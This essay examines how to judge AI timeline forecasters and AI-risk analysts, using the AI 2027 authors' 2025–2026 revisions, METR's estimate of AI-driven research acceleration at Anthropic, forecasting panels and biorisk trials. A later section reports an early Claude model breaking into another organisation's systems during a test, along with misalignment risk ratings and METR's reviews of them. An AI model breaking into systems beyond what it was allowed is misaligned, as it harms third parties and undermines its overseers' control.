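If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, Lifland's revisions will have halved his error, while Kokotajlo's will have reduced his only from 1.5 years to 1.3. Kokotajlo would still be far ahead because he started with a much better forecast. The two would resemble Ruth and Omar, except that Lifland, unlike Omar, would not have caught up. If AGI takes until the 2040s, Lifland would have done better by not revising.

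But Kokotajlo reached his good starting point in 2023 by revising. His first recorded median was 2070, and 2027 was the fifth date he gave, so anyone who says his "first forecast" was right is leaving out four earlier ones.

### How *AI 2027* had done by early 2026

*AI 2027* made many predictions for 2025, so its authors could check whether their later dates were justified. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared how fast each measured quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

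| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends partly on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their results. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They thought the 75% and 84% were less informative and used the less flattering 65% as their headline figure. The length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace in their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had shown readers, because the graph contained an error. Forecasters who grade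 themselves can choose which version of a forecast to grade, so it helps that Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both comparisons.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for that changed the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Yet Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time for AI that only matches top experts was December 2030. His 2025 revisions had therefore moved his forecast later than his own scenario implied, even after adjusting it for slower progress. He may have had other reasons to expect delay, but this is some evidence that he had revised too far.

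The grade rose as more data came in. A note added to the post puts the pace at about 75% as of July 2026, and the authors' August re-evaluation gave 70–90%.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

During 2026 the group published forecasts for three different milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
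- A Superhuman AI Researcher does the same for research, so that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group means this when it says AGI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
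| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives checkable reasons for the April revision. METR had improved its measurements of time horizons, and new models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

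Kokotajlo also reduced what he thought an Automated Coder would need to do. He had required it to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. He now thought one-year tasks were enough, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings in task length. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months, a third of his whole revision, if growth is a plain exponential. A critic could fairly ask for more evidence for this part of the revision, since it rests on his impression of one model.

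*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a forecasting method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In this method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

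The evidence for the starting value was poor. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.2 gives spring 2029. Kokotajlo chose a value between them. The three authors described their timelines as slightly shorter and said they felt "somewhat more confident" because their modelling and evidence had improved.

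Their ranges were still wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. They also stated that their forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave the forecasts untested.

### METR's estimate and the November revision

Less than three months later, METR published the estimate that upset these forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay METR.

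METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

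Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues inferred from these figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.) By this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged AI's speed-up of research to be one of the areas where reality was behind the scenario.

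The figure of under 4% that the group disclosed for so large a speed-up came from its August model with Kokotajlo's settings. The authors' own forecasts include adjustments on top of the model, so it isn't quite what Kokotajlo himself believed. Still, he had leaned on the model, and it had failed badly. The group published new forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report, with a warning that the post might contain modelling errors because they had written it quickly. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

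| Method | Median or central date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the August model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

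Several of these methods rely on what Anthropic or its staff reported, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last method gave a later date when the model's runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

All the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The January forecast of "December 2030" and the November forecast of "2027" are more than three years apart, but the first is for AI that matches experts at everything and the second is for AI that replaces researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. His median for that milestone therefore moved from the end of 2028 to some time in 2027, a revision of about a year or a little more.

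### Three readings of the revision

One can see the November revision as a prompt and honest response to important evidence, as an overreaction to the latest number, or as a return to a forecast that Kokotajlo should never have left. These readings lead to different expectations:

| Reading | New measurements of the AI-driven speed-up | The group's later revisions | Forecast that turns out best |
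|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and about the right size | Stay near 1.7 or rise | No predictable change in the probability for a fixed date | November 2026 |
| Overreaction | Fall back | Tend towards later dates | August 2026 |
| Return to a better forecast | Stay near 1.7 or rise | Little further change | The 2027 median of 2022 to early 2025 |

The evidence that this was a prompt and honest revision is mostly about how the group behaved. It responded in five days, published the embarrassing 4%, gave several methods and looked for the fault in its model. The filtered model's median was February 2027, the most dramatic result available, but the group said only that 2027 was likely. A forecaster can do all this and still revise by the wrong amount.

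The strongest evidence of overreaction is that the revision depended so much on METR's report, which the forecasters call their biggest source. METR's range begins at 1.3. If the figure for all developers, 1.4, is closer to the truth for Anthropic, 80% of it amounts to an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.3. METR offers two explanations for the difference between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the recent growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than other companies do.

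*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the fullest case that people revised their forecasts too far. Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November he no longer agreed with it. In it, he had assumed that AI made each Anthropic researcher 7 times as fast, because staff had reported speedups of up to 12 times in informal polls. He then worked out that, if this were true, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models, and he doubted that its researchers would agree.

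OpenAI had asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of an older one. From this, Tadepalli calculates that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast. In the model he uses, that speeds up overall progress by 10–12%, compared with the 70% that Lifland and colleagues inferred. He expects the true figure to be slightly above 12%.

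He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to do so, and METR hadn't ruled it out. Some of the progress credited to AI would then have come from the extra computing power. And Google DeepMind had caught up in public models, although its reported automation of research looked more like OpenAI's than like Anthropic's. That is odd if AI's help with research now decides which company leads.

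Tadepalli's remaining objection would hold even if METR were exactly right. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field, because that step may require data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. Someone with this view had little reason to change their date for superintelligence in November. Tadepalli's argument is stronger against the group's 35–65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI than against its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

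The group's past medians don't settle whether it overreacted. Kokotajlo moved his median later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times in 2026. The reversal suggests overreaction, but the repeated moves in the same direction before and after it suggest he revised too slowly. Median dates are a poor basis for either conclusion, since even a perfect forecaster's median can drift or jump. The group's next revisions would be much easier to judge if it published probabilities for fixed dates every quarter.

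Whether the third reading is correct depends on when AGI arrives. Kokotajlo's old median of 2027 will prove closer than his January 2026 median if AGI arrives before about March 2029, which is halfway between them. Lifland's April 2025 median will prove closer than his January 2026 one if AGI arrives before about spring 2033. But AGI arriving that early wouldn't show that moving the medians later in 2025 was a mistake. In 2025, progress on most measured quantities was slower than the scenario predicted, and a forecaster who ignores slow progress because fast progress might follow is only lucky if it does. The 2025 revisions could have been reasonable in direction and somewhat too large, and still have moved the forecasts further from the truth.

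Repeating METR's measurement would be the soonest way to help decide between these readings. If METR or another evaluator got similar access to a second company and found an AI-driven speed-up near 1.7, Tadepalli's case would be much weaker. If the result were near 1.2, the November forecasts would lose their main support. Whether a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027 matters more, but it is weaker evidence for either reading, because a forecast only a little above 50% can easily turn out wrong without being a bad forecast.

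### Was the evidence already there?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the revisions went in the right direction but came late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he says many of them "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". He asks what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the companies were already saying about their pace. If he is right, the group was months late, and the five days after METR's report show only how fast it reacted once the evidence was impossible to ignore.

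Some of the evidence was public earlier. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. On 8 July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several economic models to that figure and found in all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

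In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

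So the charge is partly fair. In its public statement, the company ruled out a factor of 2 but nothing lower, so anyone who read it had reason to give 1.7 more than a 4% chance. The group had also seen the staff survey, which reported an average uplift of 4, and had discounted it. But doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by much less than a factor of 2, because progress also needs computing power, so Kwa's result didn't imply METR's. The figures closest to METR's were in a private document. Discounting a company's claims about its own speed is usually sensible, and waiting for an outsider to check them can be too.

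Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting. He gives a little under a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's forecast. The same group can revise too late and then too far. A critic who says the evidence already warranted a revision months ago could best support that claim with their own dated forecast from the summer.

### Others who moved in November

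Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2018 about forecasters shading their revisions to save face, now runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He says the risk of AI taking over within that year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He describes the change in his view in words, as a shift from a hypothetical risk at some point in the future to a severe one over the next 6 to 12 months. Readers can score the new forecast in November 2027, but they can't calculate the size of the revision from that description.

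The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had changed his view as well. For a year and a half, he had been one of the main people arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. Epoch AI, a research group, quotes his summary that models were getting more impressive at the rate expected by people with short timelines, but more useful at the rate expected by people with long ones. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He hasn't abandoned his old argument, and still thinks it wrong to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, but he now expects AI to improve itself despite those gaps in its abilities. Readers can see which step in his reasoning changed, though an earlier forecast to compare with the 2030 date would make this more useful.

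The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that transformative events might come "within months rather than years". He says in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview with Christiano pushed him further in that direction. People in the November wave were reading the same METR report and listening to each other, so a dozen revisions in the same week may reflect only two or three independent judgements.

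### Two sceptics

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has moved towards earlier dates but remains a sceptic. Epoch AI described him as having publicly argued for timelines of several decades. By late November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). If "several decades" meant at least twenty years from 2025, his forecast is now at least five years earlier, but his original timeline is too vague to give an exact figure.

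Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will cause explosive progress within three years through better software alone. For that to happen, AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computers and data, with each improvement speeding up the next. He thinks there isn't enough evidence to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the discussion, gives it more than 50%, because he thinks that companies are close to automating the whole research process and that AI's remaining weaknesses will disappear quickly once they do.

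The two agreed that this was not a huge difference, and by Bayes' rule one outcome would settle little. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55% and Erdil's is 20%, an explosion before 2029 would shift the odds towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 2.75, and no explosion by then would shift them towards Erdil's by a factor of about 1.8. Erdil also made predictions that will resolve much sooner. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Since he expects that much progress within a year and still puts full automation in 2040, he has made it clear that he would not treat those feats as a reason to revise.

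The computer scientist Joanna Bryson did not revise her forecast. In *AI will not "launch" again* (Bryson, 2026), published on 13 September, she predicts that AI will not "launch" in the next six months and argues that elections, war, inequality and the environment are the more urgent dangers. She adds that one could say superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing, and links to a post she wrote in 2013.

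Bryson's post appeared seven weeks before METR's report, so it can't show that she ignored the report. It is still hard to give her much credit or blame. No test result could count against her view that superintelligence began with writing. The six-month prediction can fail, but "launch" is undefined, and an uneventful winter would also fit most of the November forecasts. Christiano, for example, gives a two-in-three chance that superintelligence will not arrive within a year. Erdil's position is easier to judge because he gave a probability, a date and some tests that can be checked sooner. That would be true even if he hadn't revised his forecast at all.

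### Panels of forecasters

Individuals who publish timelines are unusual people, and most have few resolved forecasts. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Half of them expected AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so as a group they already expected fast progress. The survey's organisers updated the starting scores after OpenAI's o3 model raised three of them, and the table uses the updated figures:

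| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

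Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact. One was 7 points too high, and the other two were 13 and 20 points too low. The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Even if respondents had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth many of them expected would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion. The median forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem was too high, since only about 0.6% did.

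The panel did worse on three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' dangers. OpenAI raised the rating in all three areas, which were cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), models' ability to act on their own (65%), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (30%). The median forecasts' average Brier score is 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% each time. The weapons question accounts for almost two-thirds of the total penalty.

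People who expected human-level AI before 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy over one year therefore gave almost no guidance about which group to trust on when human-level AI will arrive. Some people with long timelines expect test scores to rise just as fast but think high scores mean less, so no result on these tests could have distinguished them from people with short timelines.

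The survey provides errors but no revisions, since each person forecast once. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel provides revisions without outcomes. In summer 2025 it asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. It asked again in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

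| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, but they had started lower. The gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17, and after nine months the superforecasters had only just passed the experts' starting level. Either they responded better to the year's evidence or they had more catching up to do, and nobody will know which until 2040. Both groups' averages rose, but individuals moved in both directions over the same nine months of public news. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% moved up by more than a full level and 11% moved down by more than one.

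The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, compared with about 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2033 for Lifland that April, but the questions differ. LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and the panel forecast when more than half its members would agree that it exists. Waiting for a majority to agree adds some delay, but hardly two decades. The panel finished answering in May, six months before METR's report, so its dates don't reflect any of the November revisions.

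## Judging analysts of AI threats

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be checked when AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. Forecasts of AI threats are harder to check. If one analyst puts the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe this year at 3% and another puts it at 1%, the outcome seldom shows much about whose estimate was better, because both expect a year without one. When a warning leads someone to remove a danger, the evidence that the danger was real disappears too. Companies keep much of the remaining evidence secret. Analysts also have a reason to exaggerate, because missing a real threat does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

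### What a quiet year is worth

If one analyst puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 3%, the first gives a year without one a 99% chance and the second gives it a 97% chance. The likelihood ratio for such a year is 0.99 to 0.97, or about 1.02. A reader who began the year evenly split between the two analysts would end it 50.5% in favour of the one who said 1%. Ten such years would multiply the odds in that analyst's favour by only 1.23, and doubling them would take 34 years. A catastrophe would triple the odds in favour of the higher estimate, but it would come too late for the estimate to be of much use.

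Scoring rules don't solve this. In a quiet year the two analysts get Brier scores of 0.0002 and 0.0018, while someone who says the risk is zero gets a perfect score. A ranking based only on quiet years therefore puts the most complacent analyst first.

Pooling many threats would help if they were independent. If each analyst gave the same estimate for a hundred unrelated threats and none of them happened, the odds would shift by a factor of 7.7 in one year. But AI threats are correlated, because they often involve the same models and safeguards.

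Some disagreements cannot be tested. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did, except for natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%. If no catastrophe from a natural pathogen happens, the odds favoring one of these forecasts over the other will change by less than 0.2%.

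A year can also seem quiet because nobody noticed what happened. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, cites Claude Opus 4.6's weeks in use without a major incident as one reason for confidence in the model. But a model dangerous enough to cause a major incident in half of all years would still have a 92% chance of causing none in six weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of the same model broke into another organisation's systems during a test in January, and that Anthropic discovered this in August. METR might not have called the break-in major, but nobody could have counted it in March because it had not yet been discovered.

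### When a warning works

Suppose an analyst says that a threat carries a 3% annual risk without a safeguard and 1% with it, and a company then adopts the safeguard. A sceptic says the risk was 1% all along and the safeguard does nothing. Both now expect a quiet year with 99% probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of quiet years can show which of them is right. The analyst should record both the 3% and the 1% forecasts, because if only the 3% is on record, a critic can later call it alarmism.

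Evidence about the safeguard is more useful. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the company had strong biological safeguards because it had seen worrying results in trials of how much AI helps people with biology, and that it had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Blocked attempts support analysts who said that people would try more than those who said that people would succeed, since many of the attempts might have failed anyway.

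Safeguards sometimes fail, which lets outsiders see what happens without them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. No catastrophe followed, but that is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if the gap had removed all protection against a 3% annual risk, there would have been a 97% chance of eleven months without a catastrophe, and attackers who didn't know about the gap had no special reason to try. The gap is better evidence about the company's ability to notice a failure. Analysts who had assumed that the classifiers always worked should have raised their estimates of the risk.

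### The probability and the decision to warn

An analyst who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 3% can urge precautions without claiming a higher figure. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as a precaution that halves its probability. At 3%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 1.5 times its own cost, so it is worth taking. At 1%, it prevents an expected loss of only half its cost. Analysts with these two estimates should therefore give opposite advice, although it would take decades without a catastrophe to tell which of them was right.

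An analyst who warns of a 3% risk expects nothing to happen 97 times out of 100, so a quiet year afterwards doesn't make the warning a mistake. Reporting the risk as 30% to get people's attention would be a mistake, because it would justify much more expensive precautions than a 3% risk does, and people who discovered the exaggeration would start discounting the analyst's honest estimates too.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

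Forecasters have given clearer numbers for biological weapons than for any other AI threat. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. That rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The generalists gave similar answers. According to a policy memo by the institute, 59% of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and practical laboratory biology.

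The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the experts expected that between 2030 and 2040 AI would match a group of top virologists on a test. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by the time the institute published its results in 2025.

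An expert who gave both median answers had in effect promised to multiply their forecast by five when this happened. The two answers are consistent only if the expert had put the chance of AI reaching that level in time at no more than 20%, which fits with expecting it in the 2030s. After o3's result, the expert should have moved to about 1.5% or explained why not. "The test turned out to say less about real laboratory work than I thought" would be a fair explanation if some evidence supported it. (Group medians needn't describe any one person, so a reader would have to check each expert's own pair of answers.)

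Evidence of that kind came in February 2026, when Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to work on biology tasks in a laboratory with or without help from AI. Both groups could use the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many of the 39 sessions as not completing the tasks. Four people in the group without AI admitted using it occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

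AI may still have helped, even though the trial found no significant difference. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If we treat that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results fit "no help" and "twice the success" about equally well, but fit "five times the success" hundreds of times worse. The trial should therefore have greatly changed the views of anyone who expected an enormous effect from mid-2025 models, and barely changed the views of anyone choosing between no effect and a modest one.

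The institute also asked forecasters what the trial meant for the risk of an epidemic. They said that if a future repeat found a fivefold effect, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high, as Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* explains. We can use that answer to estimate how far the first trial should have moved someone. Suppose an expert had gone up to 1.5% after o3's result, saw a 10% chance that the trial would find a fivefold effect, and would have doubled their forecast if it did. Without that finding, the forecast should be about 1.33%:

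(10% × 3%) + (90% × 1.33%) = 1.5%

Most forecasters revised slightly downwards after the trial, roughly in line with this calculation. Going back to 0.3% would have been an overreaction. The trial also tested mid-2025 models, so it is weaker evidence about the risk in 2028, when attackers may have much better models.

Superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. The two groups disagree about biological catastrophes, and their forecasts have rarely been scored against each other. However, people who usually expect little to change will look accurate when a trial finds little effect, whatever their skill. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved much closer together after they saw the results, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have been following the group.

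### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

AI companies mostly publish ratings in words, not probabilities. Anthropic's 2026 ratings of the risk from automated research, meaning AI that rapidly speeds up science and technology, went through these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic rates the risk "very low" |
| 8 May | METR agrees but finds the evidence inadequate |
| 14 August | Anthropic rates the risk "low" as of 15 July, and says it has not met its threshold for AI-accelerated research |
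| Late September | Anthropic estimates that AI speeds up its progress at least 1.5 times |
| 5 November | METR thinks the July models may already have crossed the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

The February rating comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In its May review, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of a small staff survey, in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also noted that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field supported it. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress. METR deserves credit for identifying the gap that mattered in November, although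 its staff hadn't expected AI to speed up research that much, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

In August, Anthropic said honestly that its confidence was lower because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In February, it had expected this problem and hoped to develop new methods. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company also disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products.

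The new ratings are easy to misread without the old ones beside them. The commentary for security specialists describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", but February's rating was "very low", so it had gone up a step. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, meaning AI that acts on aims its makers would reject, from "very low" to "low" after the break-ins. In February, Anthropic called this category sabotage and included innocent mistakes by AI in high-stakes work. The August category excludes them, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The rating went up even though the category had narrowed, so the like-for-like increase may have been larger than it looks.

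Anthropic had also reworded its thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons. Mowshowitz found the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He thought the biological one was too narrow, because it covers only AI that substitutes for scarce human expertise. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it is harmless in a particular case, because a company that changes a threshold when a model reaches it was never committed to it. He still gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet.

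METR's two autumn reviews had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. A veto weakens a favourable review, because readers might never have seen an unfavourable one. It matters less here because the review was harsh and Anthropic redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

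For the November review, METR had the private version of the report and much other internal data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. That is compatible with its doubt about the threshold, because such thresholds are meant to trigger a warning while harm is still unlikely.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's accompanying measurement because it thought the evidence could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since faster competitors could make the danger worse. METR helped readers somewhat by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

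Five days later, in an amended filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The threshold covers a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had met the threshold.

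Five days is a poor measure of the delay, because most of the evidence came from inside Anthropic. The company's statement came 88 days after it had said the threshold was not met, and 118 days after the date METR had doubts about. The September estimate shows that Anthropic was revising its view in between, so it may have been weeks or months late, and outsiders can't tell which. Anthropic also wasn't fully candid about why its view changed. It gave the basis for its new decision, but not what it had expected in August or which evidence raised that expectation.

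Anthropic's handling of the break-ins shows that a company can be prompt and candid and still get its first answer wrong. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents after using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, a method it chose partly for speed of disclosure. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found the January incident in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, found no further cases as serious, and published the correction on 9 September. It also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that letter. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

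### Training that overshoots

If employers and readers reward analysts for revising quickly, they may replace underreaction with overreaction. In *Rethinking the Training of Intelligence Analysts* (2016), Welton Chang and Philip Tetlock argue that US intelligence training concentrates on overconfidence and clinging to old views, and neglects underconfidence and excessive changes of mind. They add that nobody had tested the training against objective measures of good judgement. Training meant to correct underreaction can therefore cause overreaction without the trainers noticing.

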